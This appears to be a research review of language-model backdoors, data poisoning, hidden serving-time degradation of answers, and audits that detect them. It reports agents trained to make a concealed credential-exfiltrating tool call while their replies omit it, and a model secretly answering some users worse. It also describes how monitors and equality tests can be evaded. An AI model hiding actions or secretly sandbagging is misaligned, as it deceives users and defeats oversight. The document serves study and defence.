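In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that this assumption was wrong for at least one simple backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Anthropic says the team chose this harmless behaviour partly because they could measure it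 during training, without first teaching the model a task such as writing code.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but at none with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016 per cent for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The team measured success by comparing the perplexity of the models' text, a measure of how improbable the words are, with and without the trigger on 300 prompts. A rise of 50 meant visibly worse text, and the backdoored models showed rises of more than 200.

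Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an already trained model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed to create the backdoor. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution of the poisoned data. Developers therefore cannot rely on a dataset's size for protection.

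The study didn't test whether these backdoors would survive the safety training that companies normally apply before releasing a model. In a separate experiment, the team planted a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German, then continued training on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data. Anthropic says nobody knows whether the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor stays constant for models above 13 billion parameters, or for more harmful behaviours, which earlier work had found harder to plant.

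Anthropic also argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker must commit to the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the model. That advantage is smaller if the documents look unrelated to the backdoor, as they did in the *Winter Soldier* experiments.

### A hidden tool call behind an ordinary answer

A user who reads only an agent's answers may never learn what else it did. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, September 2026) demonstrated this with agents built on two Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. When the system date reached 2026, the agents carried out the user's request and also made a tool call that would have sent the user's credentials to an outsider. The destination did not exist, so no data leaked.

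The agents made the hidden call on at least 99.6 per cent of requests with the trigger and at most 0.6 per cent of those without it. In the main test, none of their replies mentioned the call. The original models, when shown the same call and its result, mentioned it in more than 90 per cent of their replies. The agents had learned from training examples in which the reply described only the legitimate work, and nobody had rewarded them for secrecy.

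As with Souly and colleagues' backdoors, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. When poisoned examples outnumbered examples without the trigger, 20 of 27 backdoored models made the hidden call on more than 2 per cent of ordinary requests, compared with 5 of 36 otherwise. The training records were not a useful guide to attack success. Four runs with the same data ended with almost identical training errors, but their attack success rates ranged from 23 to 99.7 per cent.

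Pallakonda and colleagues tried four ways to catch the agents. The most practical was to check each tool call before it ran. A small classifier screened every call, and a language model then assessed from the conversation whether the user's request justified the most suspicious ones. Together they caught every hidden call and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of legitimate ones. The classifier alone also caught every hidden call but wrongly flagged about 16.4 per cent of legitimate ones. The combined monitor requires no access to the weights and no knowledge of the trigger. Because all the harmful calls used the same command, the results show that the monitor was consistent but provide little evidence of how it would handle other payloads.

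Another method raised the temperature, which makes the model's choices more varied, to see whether the backdoor would activate without its trigger. At a very high setting, the backdoored agents made the hidden call on 2 to 4 per cent of ordinary requests, while a clean reference model made none in 12,000 trials. At a rate of 2 per cent, 200 ordinary prompts would have a 98 per cent chance of producing the call at least once. The team recognised the call because they had planted it, and they did not test whether the method would work with a hidden call they did not already know about.

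The third method compared how far training had moved each model's weights from the original. The smaller backdoored model's weights had moved 2.2 times as far as those of a clean reference model, and the larger model's about 1.5 times as far. To use this method, an evaluator has to train the clean model with the same recipe, which the supplier may not describe honestly.

Standard tests of truthfulness, bias and safety could not reliably distinguish the backdoored models from clean ones. On TruthfulQA, the larger backdoored model scored within 0.3 points of its clean counterpart. These tests measure average behaviour in ordinary use, where the two models behave almost identically.

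Tool calls leave a visible action to inspect, but researchers have also trained backdoored models to encode information in ordinary-looking wording, so that readers cannot perceive the change in output.

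## Hidden changes a provider makes while the model is running

A backdoor trained into a model stays in its weights, where an evaluator with white-box access can look for it. A provider can get a similar effect by changing only the software around the model. It can turn on such a serving-time change after an evaluation has finished and turn it off at any time. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed a change of this kind in its model Claude Fable 5, then withdrew it within about two days.

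### Between the weights and the user

A request to a hosted model passes through several layers that the provider controls.

| Layer | What it does | What a hidden change could do |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before the conversation starts | Add an instruction to answer in less detail |
| Classifier | Screens requests, usually with a separate model | Select the requests that get different treatment |
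| Activation steering | Adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activations, which strengthens or weakens some tendency | Make the model worse at one kind of task |
| Add-on weights | Loads a small learned correction, such as a LoRA, beside the main weights | Replace one behaviour with another for a single request |
| Sampler | Picks each token from the model's probabilities | Watermark the text, or make certain words rarer |

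The layers differ in how easily a user might notice a change. A hidden instruction is part of the text the model reads, so a persistent user may get the model to repeat it. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) notes that a change to the token scores leaves no text to extract, although response times or access to the model's probabilities might still reveal the change. A provider can also bypass the model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) lists stored answers and edited replies among the things a customer could receive instead of the model's own output.

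A classifier can turn any of these changes into something that works like a backdoor. Let *c*(*x*) be 1 if the classifier flags request *x* and 0 if it doesn't. The user then receives an answer *y* with probability

$$P_{\text{served}}(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}P_{\text{altered}}(y\mid x) & \text{if } c(x)=1\\[2pt] P_{\text{original}}(y\mid x) & \text{if } c(x)=0\end{cases}$$

The flagged requests are the trigger and the altered behaviour is the payload, but neither is in the weights that an evaluator would examine. The trigger can also depend on information that is not in the model's input, such as which customer sent the request. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* warns that a provider could in theory single out a demographic group, a political party or one person.

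Safety evaluations often focus on the weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, describes a main automated alignment audit that ran about 2,900 investigations on the model without its deployment safeguards. A smaller audit ran about 440 investigations with the safeguards on, all designed to provoke misuse. In more than half of those conversations, the safeguards passed requests to a different model.

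### The Claude Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but different safeguards. Classifiers screened requests to Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. If a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user received a notice.

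Anthropic handled requests about developing frontier language models differently, including requests about building the systems that train them or designing chips to run them. Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively and without telling the user that it was doing so. Anthropic has since replaced the passage describing this safeguard, but the blogger Simon Willison (2026) preserved the original. It listed three methods: modifying the prompt, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adds a small set of weights to the model. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

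On those figures, the effect appears small overall but large for the organisations concerned. If these organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened roughly 30 per cent or more of the answers they received. The share would be smaller if they were unusually heavy users.

Anthropic said it was concerned that Claude might speed up other developers who were building equally powerful systems without equivalent safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but it argued that technical enforcement would work better against the people most willing to break those terms.

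The backlash began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected reactions from open-model researchers and people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while weakening it for everyone else. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could no longer trust the model in his own field. He objected less to the cybersecurity and biology filters because users could see when those applied.

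By the afternoon of 10 June, Anthropic had told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," the company said, and apologised. In an explanation that Willison reproduced, it said that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so making it robust takes time. It said an invisible one can be narrower, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. The system card's changelog records the new policy on 11 June. In Claude's apps, Opus 4.8 now answers flagged requests and the user sees a notice. Developers using the API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have chosen to send flagged requests to another model.

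Anthropic's reason for secrecy is somewhat persuasive. Anyone who sees every refusal can learn what the classifier flags and reword the request. The company also warned that the visible version might stop more harmless requests. But secrecy also affects people whose requests the classifier never flags. A researcher who gets a poor answer about training a model cannot tell whether the model made a mistake or the provider weakened it. WinBuzzer (2026) reports a related objection, that hidden degradation could distort evaluations.

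Making the safeguard visible addressed the complaint about secrecy but not objections to the restriction itself. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Lambert welcomed the quick change but maintained that it did not fully restore trust.

Some press reports, including WinBuzzer's, describe the hidden safeguard as a measure against distillation, but the original system card listed distillation attempts among the requests with visible safeguards.

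### Did anyone detect it from outside?

The public learned of the policy because Anthropic disclosed it. Goldman traces the backlash to a paragraph in the 319-page system card, and Willison credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to it. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports instead that researchers noticed Fable 5 quietly sending requests to a lesser model, but the original card stated that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model in these cases. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the hidden effect.

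Outsiders had only about two days to look for the change, so the lack of a measurement is weak evidence that it was undetectable. An early version might have been easier to notice. Anthropic reports that prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model, and that the launched version did not increase apparent distress.

Evaluators measured the visible safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 answered about 8 per cent of the tasks in its main index. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, safeguards interrupted about 35 per cent of tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 17.6 per cent of those that Opus 4.8 completed in part or in full. The testers could separate the two groups because the software logged each switch. If Anthropic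 had weakened the answers without logging it, the testers would have had a single blended score and no reason to divide it.

Even an accidental change can go unnoticed for some time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a bug, disclosed by Anthropic in 2025, that stopped the company's serving software from picking the most likely tokens. Anthropic took weeks to find the bug, even though it put Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English prompts. A deliberate change without such obvious errors would presumably be harder to spot.

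### How the safeguard differs from the watermark

The Fable 5 safeguard and Claude's text watermark are both serving-time changes that a reader cannot see in a single answer, and Anthropic disclosed both. But the company designed the watermark to preserve the quality of answers and the safeguard to reduce it. The watermark applies to nearly all text, while the safeguard applied only to requests that a classifier had selected.

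Lasso Security found that SynthID-Text can alter refusals and tool calls, which complicates the comparison because a watermark designed to be harmless can still have harmful effects. An evaluator can look for such side effects with almost any set of prompts, but would have had to ask about the right subject to find the safeguard's intended effect.

The two also differ in how they fit Anthropic's published promises. Under Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how the model should behave, Claude should help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. Forethought argues that the safeguard plausibly worked against this commitment from outside the model. Even if Anthropic had trained Claude perfectly to be open about its limits, the user would still have received a secretly weakened answer.

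### Comparing an API with a reference model

An outsider can look for serving-time changes by comparing a provider's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this that needs only text. The tester sends the same prompts to both and measures how similar the answers are:

$$D = S_{\text{ref,ref}} + S_{\text{API,API}} - 2\,S_{\text{ref,API}}$$

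Each *S* is the average similarity between pairs of answers to the same prompt, where similarity is the number of positions at which the two answers have the same token. The first term compares reference answers with each other, the second compares the API's answers with each other, and the third compares reference answers with the API's answers.

Suppose the answer is a single word. The reference model returns "apple" half the time and "pear" half the time, while the API returns "apple" 75 per cent of the time and "pear" otherwise. Two reference answers match with probability 0.5, two API answers with probability 0.625, and one of each with probability 0.5. *D* is therefore 0.5 + 0.625 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.125. If both returned each word with the same probability, *D* would be zero apart from chance. The tester can estimate how large *D* could become by chance by sampling the reference model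 repeatedly or by shuffling the two sets of answers together.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each a fragment of Wikipedia text, and collected 10 continuations of up to 50 tokens per prompt. The test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The alterations included a green-list watermark and several kinds of quantisation, which means storing the weights less precisely to save money. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It detected every replacement of one model with another in every trial, except for some swaps between closely related Llama models, which it detected about 75 per cent of the time.

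They then tested 31 commercial services, run by nine companies, that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, using a stricter false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Eleven services gave answers that differed in distribution from those of the weights Meta had released, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Only two of the companies had disclosed any change that would affect the distribution of answers. One company's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

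A positive result shows a difference but not its cause. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* stresses that the difference could come from different weights, a new system prompt, steering or the sampler, and that an outsider may be unable to tell which. Some causes are innocent. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, compared companies that offered the same model and detected differences in 14 of 15 pairs, which they attributed to quantisation and low-level computing code. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to distinguish harmless settings from a substituted model by measuring how improbable each answer is under the claimed model. A new temperature or system prompt shifts the scores of the whole batch together, whereas a substitute produces individual answers that stay unusual at any temperature.

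### Changes that affect only some requests

Zhang and colleagues also studied a provider that sends a fraction ε of requests to a cheaper model. Their method, IRIS, asks for random numbers or strings, because each model has its own biases when it tries to be random. A classifier trained on known models marks an answer as a "tell" if the advertised model would rarely have written it. If the advertised model produces tells at rate *a* and the substitute at rate *b*, the tester should see them at rate

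$$(1-\varepsilon)\,a+\varepsilon\,b$$

When the provider diverted 30 per cent of requests to another model, IRIS detected the change in 85 per cent of trials on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7 per cent. These figures cover only pairs of models whose random answers differed enough to tell them apart. When the substitute was known in advance, IRIS could estimate the diverted fraction to within 4 percentage points.

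The tester needs many more queries when the provider diverts a smaller fraction of requests to the substitute. Suppose the substitute produces a tell in half of its answers and the advertised model does in 1 per cent. If the provider diverts 0.03 per cent of requests at random, the tester needs about 5 million answers for a 95 per cent chance of detecting the substitution, with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. If the advertised model never produced a tell, about 20,000 answers would be enough.

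The Fable 5 safeguard did not affect requests at random, so sending more queries would not have helped a tester detect it. A request for random digits or a Wikipedia continuation would presumably never have triggered its classifier, so the answers would have had the same distribution as an unaltered model's. A tester would have needed to ask about training frontier models, and perhaps to use an account at an affected organisation.

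The tester would also have needed a version without the safeguard for comparison. Anyone can download Llama and run it as a reference, but Anthropic does not release Claude's weights. Gao and colleagues suggest using earlier answers from the same service to check whether a model has changed over time. That would not have worked here, because Fable 5 had the safeguard from its first day. A partner with access to Mythos 5 might have provided a fair comparison, if that version lacked the safeguard.

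*Ventor-QTest* (2026) considers a dishonest provider that recognises likely audits and answers them with the advertised model, while giving ordinary customers something else. Keeping the test questions secret only delays this, because the provider may learn them over time. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to unofficial resellers of well-known models and warns that passing the test does not certify a service, since the test covers only the answers it samples.

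### Checking an answer by running the model again

Another approach is to check whether the declared model would have produced an answer that a user received. A verifier with the same weights could run the prompt again, but rounding differences between computers can change the result. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one model, run 1,000 times on the same prompt with no randomness in the sampling, produced 80 different answers.

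Their method, Token-DiFR, allows for this by scoring each token separately. The provider's software adds a random number to each candidate's logit and picks the highest total. This is Aaronson's watermarking rule in another form, with an ordinary random seed in place of the secret key. If the provider shares the seed, a verifier can recompute the random numbers, find the token that should have won and measure how far the provider's token fell short:

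$$\delta=\big(\ell_{\text{expected}}+T g_{\text{expected}}\big)-\big(\ell_{\text{received}}+T g_{\text{received}}\big)$$

Here ℓ is a token's logit, *g* its random number and *T* the temperature. Suppose the temperature is 1, "grey" has a logit of 2.0 and a random number of 0.1, and "overcast" has a logit of 1.6 and a random number of 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.5, so the software should have written "overcast". If the answer contains "grey" instead, δ is the difference between the totals, 0.4. A rounding difference might reverse a near tie, but frequent large gaps suggest that the provider ran something else.

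The team tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and collected about a million tokens in each configuration. When the provider followed its declared settings, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. The table shows roughly how much text the method needed to separate altered from unaltered output almost perfectly, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

| Alteration | Text needed |
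|---|---|
| Weights reduced to 4 bits | 300 tokens |
| Wrong random seed | 100–500 tokens |
| Lower precision in the model's stored working memory | 1,000–5,000 tokens |

The method did worse when the verifier had to accept several types of hardware as honest. On the largest model, it could not reliably detect a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 unless the verifier and provider used matching hardware.

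In a second version, the provider also sends a compressed record of the model's activations. With this record, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights. This version checks the model's computation but not how the software chose the words, so a provider could produce an answer some other way, run it through the declared model afterwards and send a valid record.

If a change affects only a few people, re-running has a major advantage over comparing samples because it can check a single suspicious answer. A researcher who doubted Fable 5's advice on training a model could have submitted that answer, and a few hundred tokens might have shown whether the provider had changed the model. This is still a prediction, because Karvonen and colleagues tested reduced precision, wrong settings and sampling bugs, but not steering vectors or altered prompts. If auditors instead picked 10,000 answers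 at random from all traffic, the safeguard would have weakened only about three of them.

For this method to work, the provider must record the seed and disclose the exact settings and the full input, including the system prompt. Someone the user trusts must also have the weights. Anyone can already run a limited check on an open model by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the need for a seed. For a closed model such as Claude, the provider would have to give an independent verifier access to the weights. If the text were watermarked, the verifier would probably also need the watermark key.

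Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that a provider had run a particular model without revealing its weights. But one system that Karvonen and colleagues cite takes about 2,646 seconds to produce a proof for each token of a 7-billion-parameter model, so proving a 300-token answer would take about nine days. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) presents secure hardware that certifies what it runs as a possible way to prove which model a provider is using, but providers would have to adopt it.

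### Pledges and system specs

All these checks need an honest description of what the provider is supposed to be running. Forethought proposes that companies publish one. This system spec would describe the whole service, including any classifiers, hidden instructions and steering. Several companies already have a model spec, which sets out how they want a model to behave. They could also declare that this spec applies to the deployed system as well as to the model.

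Forethought also wants companies to pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that change or weaken answers under certain conditions. That pledge alone would not have prohibited the Fable 5 safeguard, because Anthropic disclosed it. Forethought therefore adds that companies must announce any conditional intervention prominently, and a new section deep in a system card would not be enough. Claude's watermark could meet this standard, since Anthropic has announced it publicly and does not apply it only to selected requests.

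A pledge would give employees clear grounds to report a violation, and it might also help a company resist outside pressure. Forethought worries that once companies have the tools to alter answers selectively, governments could push them to use those tools for other purposes, as governments have pushed social networks to hide or promote certain posts.

Forethought concedes that a voluntary pledge offers rather weak protection, about as much as a model spec does, and expects outside verification to replace it eventually. Whistleblowers can report only changes they know about, and a small team could alter the answers a few customers receive without many colleagues noticing. A system spec can also be so vague that almost any hidden change would comply with it, for example if the provider writes only that it "may adjust responses for safety".

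Even a complete system specification with reliable verification would show only that the provider had run the declared weights in the declared way. If those weights contained a backdoor, every answer, including harmful ones, would pass the check.

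## What can be proved about undetectable backdoors

Whether an evaluator can find a backdoor in a model's weights depends partly on how the trainer planted it. Theorists have proved that some backdoors in simple networks cannot be detected by any feasible test. But a proof from October 2026 shows that when a backdoor is planted through ordinary poisoned data, a defender with enough examples can work out its trigger rule.

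### A trigger that works like a signature

A digital signature shows who approved a message. The signer produces it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the secret key, producing a valid signature is computationally infeasible, even for someone who has seen signatures on many other messages.

In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues used digital signatures to show that a trainer can put a backdoor in any classifier. The altered classifier treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature on it. A checking routine runs alongside the original classifier and replaces its answer if the signature is valid. Otherwise, the answer is unchanged.

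Testing can find a valid signature only by extraordinary luck. If each guess has a 2<sup>−128</sup> chance of success, a tester who tries a billion inputs a second would need about 10<sup>22</sup> years on average. Choosing the inputs cleverly doesn't help, because an efficient way to find a trigger would also be an efficient way to forge signatures. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, and so does the proof that Christ, Gunn and Zamir's text watermark is undetectable.

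Reading the weights doesn't let anyone produce a trigger, because the public key inside the model can only check signatures. But someone reading them may well notice the checking routine, which the construction isn't designed to hide. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* describes a working version for image classifiers that does the check in a block separate from the network, where anyone who receives the whole system could see it. The backdoor can also serve as an ownership mark that further training does not weaken, although a copy made by distillation would lack it.

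Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also proved that a trainer can protect a backdoor from further training. They can turn any network into one that gives the same answers, has one extra layer and does not change at all under gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights. The unchanged weights would be an obvious warning sign to an evaluator who tried to fine-tune the network, since an honestly trained network's weights would normally change.

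The signature result also limits what we can certify by testing. Even if a training method guaranteed that tiny changes to an input never alter the answer, no efficient black-box test could distinguish its classifiers from backdoored ones in which every input has a nearby version that the classifier gets wrong.

### Tampering with the random numbers

The same team hid a backdoor from people who can read every weight, but only in networks with one hidden layer. Their main example uses random Fourier features. The trainer draws the hidden layer's weights at random, leaves them alone and trains only the output layer. The classifier is

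$$h(x)=\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

where *g<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>* are random and *w<sub>i</sub>* comes from training. A dishonest trainer draws the random numbers from a distribution with a faint regular pattern along one secret direction. Adding a small secret vector to an input then flips the sign of every cosine, which reverses the answer. Detecting the pattern is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, on which much of modern cryptography relies. A second version uses a different type of hidden unit and relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

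The trainer can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers, while following the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. A proof that the training ran correctly would therefore not rule out a backdoor. The customer would also have to supply the random numbers, or use a procedure that stops the trainer from choosing them alone.

Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get this backdoor's secret vector. The backdoor may also give its owner little extra power. Bogdanov and colleagues, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation, report that people without the secret can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause a wrong answer) in the cosine network. The 2022 team also left open whether the backdoor would survive training that updates the hidden layer, as training usually does.

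Two later constructions extend white-box undetectability to larger networks, but each compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has also been modified. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), both models have gone through indistinguishability obfuscation, a still impractical technique that scrambles programs so that no efficient test can distinguish two with the same behaviour. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues proved under the sparse PCA assumption that no efficient test can reliably distinguish their backdoored image classifiers from the original ones with random noise added to the weights. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12.

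### Hiding a backdoor from unlimited computing power

All these white-box proofs assume that the tester has limited computing power. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues dropped that assumption for feedforward networks, in which data passes through the layers in one direction, if they meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies *n* input numbers by a matrix of random numbers to produce *m* outputs, where *m* is much smaller than *n*. Training never changes this matrix.
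- The later layers roughly preserve distances. A small change in what they receive cannot cause a very large change in the output, and a large change cannot cause a very small one.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel brightnesses from 0 to 255.

The trainer picks a secret vector *z*, whose entries are all 1 or −1, and draws the random matrix *A* so that *Az* is almost zero. For any input *x*,

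$$A(x+z)=Ax+Az\approx Ax$$

The later layers therefore receive almost the same numbers for *x* and *x* + *z* and give almost the same output. Such a pair is called a collision. Under standard assumptions about lattice problems, nobody without *z* can efficiently find a collision anywhere near as close.

Drawing the matrix this way introduces a slight bias. Some random matrices have more possible secret vectors than others, and the trainer is more likely to end up with one of those. The team proved that the number of possible vectors varies little between matrices, so the bias is small. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their two bounds are

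$$\text{distance}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}},\qquad\qquad \text{strength}\;\gtrsim\;\frac{2^{\,n/m}}{\beta\sqrt{nm}}$$

The distance is the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, which equals the largest advantage any test can have in telling them apart. The strength measures how much closer the trainer's collisions are than any that others can find efficiently. The number β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances.

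If the first layer reduces a million input numbers to 1,000, the distance is about 0.03 and 2<sup>*n*/*m*</sup> is 2<sup>1,000</sup>, a number with 302 digits. Stronger compression hides the backdoor better and makes it more powerful.

A simple test comes close to the limit. The evaluator adds up the squares of all the entries in the first layer. The total averages *mn* for an honest matrix and about *m* less for a backdoored one, because each backdoored row has almost no component in the direction of *z*. In the example, the backdoor lowers the average total of a billion by about 1,000, but chance typically moves the total by about 45,000. The test's advantage is just under 0.01. Someone looking for a text watermark could increase such a small advantage by combining many responses, but each model has only one first layer, so an evaluator would need thousands of separately backdoored models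 from the same trainer.

The team's demonstrations do not fully match the theorem. They trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothing, with a first layer that reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A classifier that used the network's output was about 89 per cent accurate, so a network can meet the three conditions and still be useful. The network also placed an altered picture of an ankle boot much closer to the original than to another boot. But √(256/784) is 0.57, so the formula offers little assurance that this backdoor is hidden. The team left the exact distance for this backdoor to future work.

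In a separate test on single layers, the secret vector produced outputs roughly 200 to 400 million times closer to zero than the best result from three other algorithms. The team made *Az* too small for their proof of undetectability to apply. They think efficient tests would still fail to detect a backdoor this strong, but have not proved it.

The theorem covers only a restricted class of feedforward networks, which excludes transformers, the networks behind chatbots. It would also exclude most image classifiers, which fail the second condition because they reduce their data to a few categories. The backdoor gives the trainer only colliding inputs, which might make an image-matching system treat an altered picture as the original. The theorem does not show that someone could undetectably train a chatbot to write insecure code on a certain date.

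### One secret with two uses

Bogdanov and colleagues interpret the secret vector both as a hidden power for a malicious trainer and as an ownership mark. To check the mark, a verifier runs the model on *z* and on an all-zero input and tests whether the outputs nearly match.

Revealing *z* in a dispute would let anyone create collisions. The team suggests using zero-knowledge proofs instead, which would convince a verifier that the owner knows *z* without disclosing it. Either way, the same vector can serve as a harmless mark or a harmful backdoor, depending on how its owner uses it.

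### Why poisoning cannot hide a trigger rule

The constructions above require control over the model's weights, its code or its random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only add poisoned examples to the training data cannot install a trigger rule that is easy to use but infeasible for others to learn.

Let *V*(*x*) be 1 if input *x* is a trigger and 0 if it is not. The attacker prepares a set *S* of inputs and uses *V* to decide which ones should get the payload as their answer. Training on *S* produces the backdoored model. Let *B* be 1 if a model gives the payload on *x* and 0 otherwise. Then

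$$h_S(x)=B\big(\mathrm{Train}(S),\,x\big)$$

is a classifier for triggers. To use it, someone trains a model on the labelled examples, gives it an input and sees whether the payload appears. If the backdoor misses a share ε<sub>1</sub> of triggers and misfires on a share ε<sub>0</sub> of other inputs, the classifier's error rate is at most

$$\varepsilon_1\Pr[V(x)=1]+\varepsilon_0\Pr[V(x)=0]$$

For example, suppose a backdoor works on 95 per cent of triggers and misfires on 2 per cent of other inputs, and half the inputs are triggers. The classifier is then wrong 3.5 per cent of the time. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and get an equally accurate classifier. Poisoning also cannot install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn, because successful training would be an efficient algorithm for learning that rule. A secret key doesn't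 change this, since it can affect the weights only through the labels.

Kaneko tested the argument on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, and took the remainder after dividing by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. The defender trained the same base model on the same number of labelled examples, but to say whether a list was a trigger instead of producing the payload. The table shows their accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

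| Model | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

Under the hard rule, the attacker's models scored 82 to 87 per cent on their training examples. They had memorised many of these examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones. Sixteen numbers are too few for cryptographic security, so this result shows only that ordinary fine-tuning fails on the hard rule.

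Three published backdoors for text, triggered by a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words, gave similar results. The attacker's accuracy was 86, 79 and 90 per cent, and the defender's was 84, 80 and 88 per cent. Making these triggers hard for particular detectors to find did not make them hard to learn from examples.

The lemma is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a model has a backdoor. It assumes that the defender has representative triggers with correct labels. If a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, collecting 10,000 examples from ordinary traffic would take about ten billion prompts, and someone would still have to recognise the triggers. Kaneko used trigger inversion, which searches a backdoored model for inputs that activate the backdoor, to obtain labels for one family of rules. This worked well when the trigger was one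 or two strings, but when it required ten strings at once, most runs failed to reach 95 per cent accuracy.

The proof also does not cover training examples that the attacker has optimised against the secret, so it does not apply to the texts in *Winter Soldier*, which contained neither the trigger nor the payload. It does not cover the backdoors of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues or those of Bogdanov and colleagues either, because these are inserted through the code or the random numbers. The lemma is therefore more reassuring about outsiders who poison data in simple ways than about a company that controls the whole training process.

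### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

An evaluator who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor might still recognise a trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game in which the defender can read the whole model:

1. The attacker chooses an original function *f* and how its inputs are distributed.
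2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* that gives a different answer on *x*\* but disagrees with *f* on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with *x*\*, and has to say which.

Detecting the backdoor depends on the trigger being random. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could make the original and backdoored functions look interchangeable, and the defender could only guess whether a function was backdoored.

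With unlimited computing power, the defender's success depends on the VC dimension *d* of the class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender can win with probability close to 1 if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*. The defender trains several fresh copies on small samples of the model's own answers, combines their answers to the suspicious input by vote, and compares the result with the model's answer. The samples rarely include an altered answer, so the copies mostly learn the original function.

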